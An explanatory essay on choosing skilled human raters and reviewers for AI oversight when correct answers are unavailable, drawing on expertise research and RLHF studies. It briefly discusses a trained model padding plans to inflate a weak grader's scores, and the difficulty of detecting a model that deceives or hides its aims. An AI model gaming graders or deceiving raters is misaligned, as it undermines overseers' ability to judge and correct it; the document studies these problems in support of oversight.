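# Identifying competent human overseers when correct answers are unavailable

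## Why rater skill is hard to see on tasks nobody can check

Developers train and test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human judgment. Much of that judgment comes from raters, often contractors, who score, rank or label a model's outputs. Red-teamers try to find a model's harmful or faulty behaviour before others do. For specialised material, a developer may bring in expert reviewers, who are raters trained in a field such as virology or machine learning.

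During training, ratings determine which outputs a model learns to produce more often. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before release, ratings and red-team findings inform decisions about how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. Both uses depend on the skill of the raters and red-teamers.

When the correct answers are known, a developer can check raters' work against them. But models now work on problems where nobody has the answers, or where getting them would take months. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably check unaided. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who work on AI assistance for raters at Google DeepMind, say such methods are needed because models are doing more complex work, which makes their outputs harder to verify. AI assistance may help, but developers still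 have to choose which raters to give it to.

In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) identify specialisation as a further difficulty, since a hard problem may span several fields and an expert knows only one. They propose asking each specialist only about their own field. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. If there are K possible answers and a model avoids the ruled-out one in a fraction q of cases, its estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and q = 0.9, the estimate is 0.7. The method needs no answer key, but it assumes that the cardiologist is right about heart disease.

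### Research plans as an example

Running every experiment an AI model proposes would show which plans succeed, but it would be too slow and expensive. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), 25 machine-learning experts compared AI-written plans instead. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals for AI safety research, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They scored the proposals alone, then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, their preferences between two proposals matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

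The ground truth for an item is its correct answer, established independently of the raters being tested. For a research plan, it would be the result when a team carried the plan out. Validity is how closely a rater's judgments track what they are supposed to measure. A specialist with high validity gives high scores to the plans that would have worked. Reliability is how closely repeated judgments of the same item agree, whether they come from one rater or several. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that prove correct. A specialist who says they are 80% sure of each of fifty choices is well calibrated if about forty turn out right.

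A developer can measure reliability without ground truth, and for research plans it tends to be low. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) measures it for 98 research proposals that experts had rated for novelty, most of them only twice. It randomly splits each proposal's ratings in half, averages each half and correlates the averages across proposals. The mean correlation over 2,000 splits was 0.262. Half a panel is noisier than a whole one, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the figure upwards: 2 × 0.262 / (1 + 0.262) = 0.415, with a 95% interval from 0.113 to 0.605.

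In standard test theory, a score's correlation with the truth cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, which here is about 0.64. But high reliability would not guarantee accuracy, because specialists who all rewarded fashionable topics could agree almost perfectly and still be wrong about which plans work.

### The circularity

A developer needs correct answers to measure a rater's skill, but it hired the rater because no correct answers were available. *Who's the Best?* (2014), a paper on the psychology of expertise, treats a judge as a measuring instrument with three properties: discrimination (giving different judgments to items that differ), consistency (giving the same judgment when the same item returns) and validity. Discrimination and consistency are easy to observe, but assessing validity requires ground truth. A more senior expert could check the rater, but somebody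 would then have to show that the senior expert judges better.

Baig and colleagues acknowledge that on the hardest tasks human judgment has to serve as ground truth, even though the humans disagree. They kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. On the resulting 92 pairs, they reported 77% accuracy for experienced researchers, where accuracy means agreement with another researcher's label. The study did not test whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

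Low agreement does not identify the weak rater either. If two raters choosing between pairs of plans are right with probabilities p and q and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Two mediocre raters who are each right 62% of the time agree on about 53% of pairs. An excellent rater at 90% and a near-guesser at 54% also agree on about 53%, as do two raters who are each right only 38% of the time. A developer who sees only the agreement rate cannot tell these cases apart. A larger panel provides more information, but only under assumptions about how its members make mistakes.

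The same problem arises in high-stakes evaluations. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, experts rated how much the model would help somebody develop a chemical or biological weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists judged its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0. They may have tested different scenarios, or one of them may have been bad at getting the model to help, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

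In another exercise for the same document, five teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model let generalists largely overcome the expertise gap. That may be right, but graders who lacked the skill to recognise specialist work would have produced the same result. The specialists did notice a tradeoff between resistance genes that the model had not flagged, so a sharp grader might have found at least one difference.

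### What a bad choice costs

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows how a rater's preferences get into a model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a labeller, which is another word for a rater, ranks between four and nine responses to a prompt. Nine responses yield 36 pairs. A separate network, the reward model, assigns each response a number r, and training adjusts that network to shrink the average over all pairs of

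−log σ(r of the preferred response − r of the rejected response), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the response the labeller preferred 2 points above the other, and 2.13 when it scores that response 2 points below. Training therefore raises the score of whichever response the labeller picked, right or wrong. Reinforcement learning then teaches the language model to write responses that score highly. If the specialists judging research plans are easily impressed by technical detail, the model will learn to supply it.

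Goel and colleagues observed a similar problem with a weak grader, though theirs was a model, not a person. A frozen copy of the language model graded plans written by the version in training, using a list of requirements for each research goal. Its scores kept rising, but from about training step 120, the scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, began to diverge from them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect inflated the weaker grader's scores. The weak grader's scores for cost and effort rose while the stronger grader's fell.

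Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. Human experts preferred its plans to the untrained model's in 70% of comparisons, but on feasibility, which included freedom from unnecessary steps, it won only 36.4%. So people could already see some of the padding. The project avoided worse results because it had a better grader available, but a developer training one of the most capable models has no stronger model to consult. Goel and colleagues expect such a developer to need human experts for these checks, but an expert with the weak grader's preferences would have approved the later plans.

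A study that uses ratings for evaluation may fail to answer its question if nobody can tell how skilled the raters are. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a package of research instructions improved AI-written plans for a lung-cancer study. Two experts scored 21 outputs from 1 to 7 without knowing which were written with the package. Those written with it averaged 0.39 points higher. But the experts' scores for the same output differed by an average of 0.67 points, and their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when raters give identical scores, was −0.15. Negative values can arise in small samples when the outputs are of similar quality, so the figure does not prove that either expert was incompetent, but it does mean that the average of their scores was not a stable measure of quality.

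### How developers have chosen raters

For most of RLHF's history, developers have looked for raters who agree with them, but many early raters did not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a project in which researchers chose among four options, so chance agreement would be 25%. They agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Researchers on a later summarisation project gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and agreement between the two groups reached 77%, higher than the 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

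OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI as labellers for InstructGPT, choosing them partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers on which content was sensitive and how to rank outputs. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement. Researchers also graded answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. OpenAI then hired a second group from the same vendors without any test, to check whether its results would hold for other people. The screened labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3%, so the screening had evidently not produced a more unanimous group. Neither figure compares the labellers' judgments with correct answers, so neither shows which group judged better.

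*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes this as the "extension" model, in which annotators extend the designers' own judgment. OpenAI's researchers had written that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Under this model the screening makes sense, because the researchers' answer is right by definition. That may be adequate for judging the tone of an everyday reply, but it is not adequate for research plans, where specialists are hired to catch what the researchers miss. A specialist who is right where the researchers are wrong loses marks on such a test.

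Others besides OpenAI have used this approach. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening labellers. It also mentions one project that started with a group of "super-raters" who agreed closely with experts, then expanded the group in rounds.

The large laboratories' more recent documents disclose less about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, reports the InstructGPT labellers' countries, ages and education, but found no further information for GPT-4 and later work. In its account of training data, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions material from "human trainers" but discloses nothing about who they are or how the company chooses them.

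Anthropic's September 2026 system card has a short section on crowd workers. It lists their tasks (choosing between outputs, safety evaluation and adversarial testing) and expectations for their pay and working conditions, but not how they are selected. The company refers readers to a separate compliance framework for information on outside experts. Its account of the weapons tests gives the reviewers' fields, such as virology and chemical defence, but not the criteria for choosing reviewers within them.

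Research papers tend to disclose more about their raters, mostly their backgrounds. Baig and colleagues recruited people with six months to four years of experience in the field from a safety research fellowship and an independent research centre. Goel and colleagues used experts ranging from graduate students to senior practitioners. They assigned three people from the relevant topic to each research goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. Where Yao and colleagues describe the background of their non-expert reviewers, they don't describe that of their two experts. Any of these backgrounds may or may not predict good judgment.

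### Evidence that needs no answers

A developer without ground truth can still test a rater indirectly. The developer can give the rater the same research plan twice, some time apart, and check whether the two scores match and whether different plans get different scores. The developer can also compare the rater's scores with other raters' scores for the same plans, using either an agreement statistic or a model that estimates each person's error rate. A third method is to ask the rater to predict the other raters' answers and measure how close the predictions are. A fourth is to use a substitute task that has answers, for instance by mixing old plans whose results are known in with the new ones. All of these tests stand in for validity, and a bad rater can pass any of them. A rater who always rewards length will score consistently, agree with colleagues who do the same, and predict their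 answers well. The old plans could expose that habit, provided that judging them takes the same skill as judging the new ones.

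## First, judge whether the task allows anyone to be skilled

A selection test will have a top scorer even when no candidate has any skill. If twenty candidates each guess on twenty two-option questions, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them gets 14 or more right. A developer who hires the top scorer will get a rater who is right half the time. A longer test would make lucky scores easier to detect, but without ground truth the developer can't score any test. It is therefore worth asking first whether people can become good at the task at all. Psychologists have studied that question in other professions for decades, and the answer depends largely on the task.

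### What makes skill possible

Daniel Kahneman's experiments showed intuitive judgment going wrong, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuitions are often right. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that the two expected to disagree about when to trust experts but mostly agreed. They settled on two conditions. The task must offer regular cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to the outcome. The person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback.

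Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found that they were using a range of signs, some missing from the medical literature. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. The cues don't have to be certain, since poker players can learn to recognise good bets even though good bets often lose.

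The second condition depends on the first because experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*. Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Kahneman and Klein use the term "wicked" for environments like that of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. He infected them, and their illnesses must have seemed to confirm his hunches.

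*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) compared expert performance across professions. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and tended to find experts unimpressive. Cognitive scientists had mostly studied static fields, such as physics, and thought better of experts. Shanteau attributed the disagreement to this difference in fields. Livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters, mathematicians, accountants and grain inspectors showed skill, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Shanteau also listed the task features associated with good and poor performance.

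| Features of tasks with good judges | Features of tasks with poor judges |
|---|---|
| The material stays the same | The material changes |
| Decisions concern things | Decisions concern behaviour |
| Experts agree about the material | Experts disagree about the material |
| Problems are fairly predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
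| The task repeats | Each case is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem divides into parts | The problem does not divide |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The list doesn't weight its features, and some of them may be results of skill as much as causes. For example, experts may agree about the material because they have learned to judge it well. The most useful features for a developer are probably the ones it can change. It can't make research outcomes predictable, but it can divide a problem into parts, supply decision aids and sometimes arrange feedback.

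Nurses, physicians and auditors appear among both the good and the poor performers. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. An auditor may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A developer should therefore judge whether each task allows skill separately, even when the same expert will do all of them.

### Wine judges and fingerprint examiners

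If a judge gives the same wine bronze once and gold another time, at least one of those scores is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct one. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) used this fact to test between 65 and 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. Only about half of the panels gave awards that depended solely on the quality of the wine.

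Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, later suggested that an expert judge should score at least 0.7 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. In each of two studies, fewer than 30% of the judges would have met that standard. The share depends on the cutoff, but a competition that hired from this pool would mostly get people who could not reproduce their own scores. The format may be partly to blame, since a judge could do worse tasting thirty wines in one flight than tasting five.

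Fingerprint examiners did far better on a task that also looks subjective. They compare a latent print, such as a smudged mark left at a crime scene, with a cleaner print from a known person, using their own expertise and no numerical standard for a match. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs each, from a pool of 744. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. They made the test hard by taking the non-matching pairs from searches for similar prints in an FBI database covering more than 58 million people.

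The examiners declared a false match in only 6 of 4,083 comparisons, or 0.1%. They missed true matches more often, wrongly excluding 7.5% of them, and 85% of examiners made at least one such error. Unlike many raters, they could also call a comparison inconclusive or reject the latent print as unusable, and rejections made up 23% of all decisions. The low rate of false matches therefore partly reflects examiners knowing when not to answer.

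About seven months later, the researchers gave 72 of the examiners 25 pairs they had already seen, without telling them so. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) report in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* that the examiners repeated 89.1% of their match decisions and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. On comparisons the examiners had called difficult, they repeated only about 70% of their decisions, so even skilled professionals are inconsistent on some items.

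These percentages aren't directly comparable with the wine results, because Hodgson counted judges and Ulery and colleagues counted decisions. Still, the gap is wide, and Shanteau's list only partly predicts it, since wine in a glass is as static as a fingerprint and tasting is just as repetitive. The clearest difference is that a fingerprint either came from a given finger or did not, so someone can find out who was right, while wine judges have no such fact to learn from.

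Where a task does allow skill, choosing people carefully can prevent many errors, even if it excludes only one person. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) describes a newer test of 156 examiners, who declared false matches in 0.2% of their responses to non-matching pairs. Excluding one participant would have removed more than half of those errors.

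### How much of the error comes from the task

Psychologists use the lens model to divide a judge's accuracy into parts. A judge sees several cues about each case and makes a judgment. Researchers then fit two linear equations, one that predicts the real outcome from the cues and one that predicts the judge's own judgments from the same cues. The parts combine as follows:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

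- r_a is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes, which measures the judge's validity.
- R_e is how well the cues predict the outcome.
- R_s is how well the second equation reproduces the judge's judgments. It is high when the judge uses the cues in a steady way.
- G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues correctly.
- C covers whatever the judge knows that the linear equations miss. It averages only about 0.08, so researchers often leave it out.

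If a reviewer of research plans has G = 0.9 and R_s = 0.8, and the cues predict success well (R_e = 0.9), the reviewer's judgments correlate 0.65 with the outcomes. If R_e is 0.2, the correlation drops to 0.14. In that case, even a reviewer with perfect knowledge and steadiness could reach only 0.2, unless they noticed something that the listed cues leave out.

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, pooled 31 studies with 1,055 participants and 49 judgment tasks. They excluded studies that gave judges feedback during the task, because people at work seldom get it. The average correlation between judgment and outcome was 0.39, or 0.45 after correction for measurement error and similar problems. The uncorrected averages by field were 0.22 in psychology, 0.39 in education, 0.40 in medicine and 0.50 in business.

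Accuracy varies far more between individual tasks than between fields. Forecasters' predictions of the next day's maximum temperature correlated 0.96 with the actual temperature, but seven meteorologists who judged the chance of hail from radar scans reached only 0.43. In business, executives, managers and sales staff reached 0.75 when predicting a magazine's advertising sales, while professional analysts reached 0.12 when predicting the returns on securities. Interpreters of polygraph recordings reached 0.23 when judging whether somebody was telling the truth about a theft. Psychologists' and case managers' forecasts of which new prison inmates would be violent had a correlation of −0.01 with the outcomes.

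Experts averaged 0.37 across all the tasks and students 0.40. These averages are hard to compare because the two groups mostly judged different things, and only one of the studies compared them on the same tasks.

The results for experts in psychology are harder to interpret. Their knowledge score, G, was only 0.17, while the cues appeared to predict outcomes well, with R_e at 0.80. That R_e may be misleading, because three of the four tasks involved predicting violence from 17 or 19 cues in groups of only 33 or 40 people. In groups that small, an equation with that many cues would correlate at about 0.7 with purely random outcomes. Unless the original studies corrected for this, the cues may have been close to worthless, and the low G may not mean that the experts used good information badly. A developer without outcomes has even less information, because it can't calculate R_e and has to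 estimate from the nature of the task how much anyone could know.

### Five oversight tasks

The conditions come from other professions, but they give a rough forecast for the work that developers ask raters to do.

Checking a citation is the most favourable case. The rater checks whether the cited work exists and supports the claim. The material doesn't change, the question divides into parts, and a supervisor can settle a dispute within minutes by pointing to the passage. Noticing that a passage supports only a weaker claim takes some skill, but a rater can learn this from corrections. Differences between raters will probably be due more to care than to talent.

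Code review gives good feedback on some faults and almost none on others. If a reviewer approves a function that crashes, a test may fail the same afternoon. A security hole may stay hidden for years, and nobody may trace it back to the reviewer once it is found. Silence is ambiguous in this case and can be misleading, because a reviewer who approves insecure code and hears nothing will tend to feel vindicated. A developer should treat finding functional bugs and finding security holes as separate skills, since a good record of finding bugs is weak evidence of skill at finding security holes.

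Grading a long proof offers very regular cues, since each step either follows or does not. Feedback is good whenever somebody finds an error. Kahneman and Klein note that weaker chess players can see the merit of a top player's move once someone leads them through it, and a gap in a proof is often similarly hard to find but easy to recognise. If the proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check each step. Otherwise, a grader who passes a flawed proof learns of the mistake only if a later reader catches it, and fewer people read longer proofs closely. Graders can therefore become skilled, but they may be better at confirming the faults they find than at knowing how many they miss.

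Comparing research proposals comes close to failing both conditions. Results take months or years, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. The rejected proposal usually never runs, so reviewers can't learn whether it would have done better than the one they approved. The near-chance agreement among the researchers in *TASTE* is about what one would expect from such a task. Some parts of the job come closer to meeting the conditions, such as judging whether a sample is large enough to detect an effect or whether a planned experiment fits its budget. These questions have regular cues, and researchers who have run many experiments have had feedback on them.

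Judging whether a model is deceptive has the poorest feedback of the five. When a deception works, the rater believes the model was honest and never learns of the mistake. False alarms are also hard to clear up, since the model's denial proves nothing. The model's behaviour may change each time the developer retrains it, so a cue that worked on last year's version may no longer work. The closest human comparisons, interpreting polygraphs and auditing for fraud, are not encouraging. Some cases do have answers, though. If a model reports that it ran a test, the rater can check the logs and learn from the result. A rater with a good record on those cases has shown skill at spotting false reports, but that skill may not extend to a model that hides its aims.

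### Skill without feedback

Poor feedback doesn't prove that nobody is skilled. Fingerprint examiners seldom learn from an independent source whether a match they made in casework was right, and for more than a century no one tested their accuracy in a large study. When Ulery and colleagues did, they found that false matches were rare. The examiners may have learned outside casework, since anyone who collects prints from known people can make practice pairs with certain answers, much as the researchers did for their matching pairs.

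Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, which is judgment without deliberate reasoning. A mathematician can check an unfamiliar argument line by line and find the error on the first attempt. A reviewer of research plans may likewise reason from general knowledge of statistics, with no feedback on past reviews. So a task that fails the second condition could still have good judges, particularly if slow analysis helps or if people can use skills learned on a similar task with better feedback.

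All this shows only that skill is possible. People normally trust experienced professionals because they assume that years of practice have corrected their mistakes. When nobody points out the mistakes, experience loses most of its value as evidence of skill, and the developer needs another reason for trust. For fingerprint examiners, test results now provide that reason. Before 2011, courts that trusted examiners were relying largely on tradition, and they happened to be right about false matches. A developer that relies on experienced reviewers of research proposals is in a similar position and doesn't know whether its trust will also turn out to be justified.

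### A pilot before any ranking

A small pilot can help settle the matter. The developer has about ten plausible raters judge a set of items, then later gives them some of the same items again, mixed in with new ones, without telling them that any are repeats. The gap need not be long. Fingerprint examiners who saw the same latent print again within the original test, typically about a week later, repeated 92% of their decisions on whether it was good enough to support a match. After seven months they still repeated 90%.

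Suppose each of ten raters sees twenty pairs of research plans twice, which makes 200 repeated choices. If everyone guesses, about 100 of the second choices will match the first, and there is only about a 2% chance that 115 or more will match. If everyone is right on 75% of pairs, and their mistakes on the two occasions are independent, each choice repeats with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, which gives about 125 matches. The pooled count can therefore separate these two cases fairly well. Twenty repeats per person are too few to rank the raters, but ranking them isn't the aim yet.

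The developer should reverse the order of the two plans on the second showing, because otherwise a rater who always picks the first one will look perfectly consistent. A fuller measure must also check that the rater distinguishes between different items. The CWS index does this by dividing a rater's discrimination by their inconsistency.

If most people in the group can't repeat their own judgments, the developer should redesign or divide the task before ranking anybody. A few people in such a group will probably still look consistent, as about a tenth of Hodgson's judges did, but some of them will have been lucky. The developer should test them on new items before making them the core of a panel.

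How to redesign the task depends on where raters' judgments are inconsistent. If raters are inconsistent on borderline cases, as the fingerprint examiners were, an "I can't tell" option or a finer scale may help. If they tire, shorter sessions are easy to try. The developer can also split a broad question about which research plan is better into narrower ones, such as whether the control group rules out the obvious alternative explanation and whether earlier work has already answered the research question. The developer can then pilot each question separately and keep those that raters answer consistently.

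A fixed formula can combine the narrow answers. In a 1970 study described by Kahneman and Klein, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A statistical model of each clinician's own judgments almost always beat the clinician on new cases. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 lens-model studies and also found that such models did better than the people they imitated, though not on every task. The models do better because they remove inconsistency, which amounts to setting R_s to 1. For the reviewer with G and R_e both at 0.9, this would raise accuracy from 0.65 to 0.81. However, the formula keeps any mistaken weights, so if a reviewer overvalues technical detail, the model will give it too much weight every time.

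The developer should then repeat the pilot on the new version. If the raters still can't reproduce their answers, the money is probably better spent carrying out a few of the plans.

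## Shortlisting candidates: what experience, credentials and confidence predict

Even if a pilot suggests that skilled people do better at a task, the developer still has to find them. Testing every applicant would be expensive, so the developer has to choose whom to test, based mostly on CVs, references and impressions from interviews.

The best evidence on how well cues such as experience, credentials and confidence predict competence comes from forecasting. Someone forecasting next year's election, like someone rating research plans, can't look up the correct answer. But after the election, researchers can check how accurate each forecaster was and whether the cues identified the good ones in advance. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects 89 correlations between various cues and accuracy from 16 papers. Because those papers used different questions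 and different people, it also compares many of the cues in a single dataset of 515 people who forecast world events for the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency.

### Reading the correlations

Most of these studies measure accuracy with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is 2(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Higher scores mean larger errors, so a negative correlation between a trait and the score means that people with more of the trait tended to make smaller errors.

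A correlation r between a trait and errors is easier to interpret as the probability that, of two candidates, the one with more of the trait is more accurate. If the trait and the errors both follow a bell curve, that probability is 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π. The table applies this approximation to results from the 515 forecasters.

| Trait | Correlation with error | Chance that the person with more of it is more accurate |
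|---|---|---|
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 50% |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 | 50% |
| Political knowledge test | −0.10 | 53% |
| Self-rated open-mindedness | −0.10 | 53% |
| Self-rated conscientiousness | 0.13 | 46% |
| Reasoning tests | −0.27 | 59% |
| Revising forecasts often | −0.32 | 60% |
| Revising forecasts in large steps | 0.45 | 35% |
| Errors on other questions | 0.74 | 23% |

A developer would like to know what is in the last row but can't, because it requires the correct answers. Even past accuracy is an imperfect guide, since its correlation from one forecasting season to the next is only about 0.45.

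A low correlation can also mislead when the people studied are already similar. Suppose reasoning ability correlates 0.5 with accuracy among all applicants, and a recruiter keeps a group whose reasoning scores have half the standard deviation. Within that group the correlation falls to about 0.28, although reasoning matters as much as before. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it affects credentials most, because nearly everyone on an expert panel has them. Even if citations don't predict accuracy among professors, professors may still judge better than laypeople.

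Correlations also rise when researchers measure accuracy on more questions, since luck then matters less. Some of the studies measured something other than accuracy, such as overconfidence.

### Degrees, citations and reputation

Degrees predict little about how well someone forecasts. In one tournament reviewed by Atanasov and Himmelstein, volunteers with more education made slightly better forecasts (a correlation with error of −0.13), but among paid online workers the correlation was close to zero (−0.03). Two studies of forecasts in the life sciences found correlations of 0.00 and −0.15 between error and the h-index, which combines how much a researcher publishes with how often others cite that work. Physicians who had worked on a clinical trial were no better than outside observers at predicting whether the treatment would work.

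In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) tested more thoroughly whether academic credentials predict forecasting accuracy. Nearly 10,000 online workers had spent ten minutes alternately pressing two keys under one of 18 incentives, such as payment per point or a donation to charity. The researchers showed 208 academics the results for three of the incentives and asked them to predict the other 15. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and doctoral students did at least as well as the academics. The least-cited third of the academics made the smallest errors. Carelessness among prominent academics seems unlikely to explain this, because they didn't finish the survey faster, and neither time spent nor reading the full instructions predicted accuracy among the academics.

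Having published on a particular incentive didn't improve accuracy either, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an advantage of more than about 5% of the average error. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found the same across a much wider range of research. Expertise in a field did not increase accuracy in their data, which cover 53,298 forecasts across 100 projects. However, UCLA Anderson Review reports that in the Forecasting Collaborative, a project in which social scientists predicted social trends, those who had published on the topic tended to be more accurate. The results may differ because familiarity with a field's data probably helps more in predicting its long-term trends than in predicting the outcome of a one-off experiment.

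Experts and laypeople are still not interchangeable. In the key-pressing study, academics' predictions missed by an average of 175 points, against 272 for online workers, mostly because the workers guessed too low for every incentive. But DellaVigna and Pope found that academics, students and online workers ranked the incentives about equally well, with an average rank correlation of about 0.4. This matters for developers because raters often only have to say which of two outputs is better. However, a layperson may not understand a virology proposal well enough to rank it at all, whereas anybody can imagine being paid to press keys.

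Reputation is a worse guide to accuracy than it seems, partly because colleagues share the same mistaken beliefs about who is good. In the study, the 15 most-cited participants were no more accurate than the rest, and doctoral students were no less accurate, but the academics had expected both differences. A recruiter who asked them for recommendations would have received a list of well-known names. For this kind of reason, Atanasov and Himmelstein, citing Burgman and colleagues (2011), distinguish expertise, which a CV can establish, from forecasting skill, which only a record of accuracy can establish.

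Fame may even be a sign of overconfidence. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked political experts' predictions and recorded how often governments, businesses and journalists sought their advice. The experts in greater demand tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). The media may prefer experts who sound certain, or attention may make experts more certain. An overconfident, famous expert could still be more accurate than an obscure one.

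### When the surer person is right

Candidates' ratings of their own expertise may not predict their accuracy, even though interviewers tend to like confident candidates. The Good Judgment Project asked forecasters to rate their expertise on each question on a five-point scale. The ratings were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.97 between one random half of the questions and the other, but they had no correlation with accuracy. A developer that checked only their consistency would have mistaken them for an excellent measure.

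Confidence in particular answers is a better predictor, though not a reliable one. DellaVigna and Pope asked participants how many of their 15 predictions would fall within 100 points of the truth. Online workers who expected five more correct predictions had an average error 44 points smaller. Among students the difference was 25 points. Among academics, the group most like a panel of expert reviewers, it was smaller still and could have been due to chance.

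In DellaVigna and Vivalt's larger dataset, more confident forecasters were less accurate. Vivalt (2025) notes that this differs from most of the literature and attributes it to a set of overconfident forecasters.

The evidence on doctors is also mixed. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed two studies in which British general practitioners diagnosed fictitious patients. In the first, 260 doctors read about nine cases on a screen, and more confident diagnoses were more often right (a regression coefficient of 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.38). In the second, 30 doctors examined twelve patients played by actors, and confidence had no visible relation to accuracy (−0.01, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.21). The second interval extends to the first study's estimate, so the results don't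 establish that confidence stops predicting accuracy in realistic conditions. Years of experience didn't help in either study, and relying on the most senior doctor in a group generally made diagnoses worse.

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) offers an explanation for why confidence is only sometimes a good guide to accuracy. Koriat paired people who had already answered two-option questions alone, adjusted their confidence ratings so that habitually bold people didn't win every time, and took the surer partner's answer to each question. When the task was to spot which of two displays contained an odd item, the surer answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the more accurate partner in each pair.

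He then used a task in which people judged which of two irregular lines was longer, including some pairs of lines that fool most people. On the ordinary pairs of lines, the more confident partner was right 85% of the time and the less confident partner 77%. On the deceptive pairs, the more confident partner was right 17% of the time and the less confident partner 34%.

Koriat's explanation is that people answer by recalling a few considerations, mostly ones that everyone shares, and feel confident when those considerations agree. When asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, many people think of Sydney's size and fame. Nearly everything they can think of supports Sydney, so people who choose Canberra have to set some of it aside and feel less sure than those who choose Sydney. Confidence therefore rises with the number of other people who give the same answer, and it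 indicates accuracy only on questions that most people get right.

Trusting the more confident answer is still sensible on questions that most people get right, but a developer that hires specialists for hard problems can't assume its questions are of that kind. If superfluous detail impresses most reviewers of research plans, the reviewer who is most confident about a padded plan will probably be wrong, and a hesitant colleague may have noticed the padding. Koriat removed people's habitual differences in confidence, so his result is about whose answer to trust on a given item and doesn't show that habitually confident people are worse judges overall.

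### Stated confidence and calibration

A developer should want candidates who are well calibrated, but can't tell from an interview whether they are. Suppose three candidates each judge 40 pairs of old research plans whose outcomes the developer knows, and say how sure they are of each choice.

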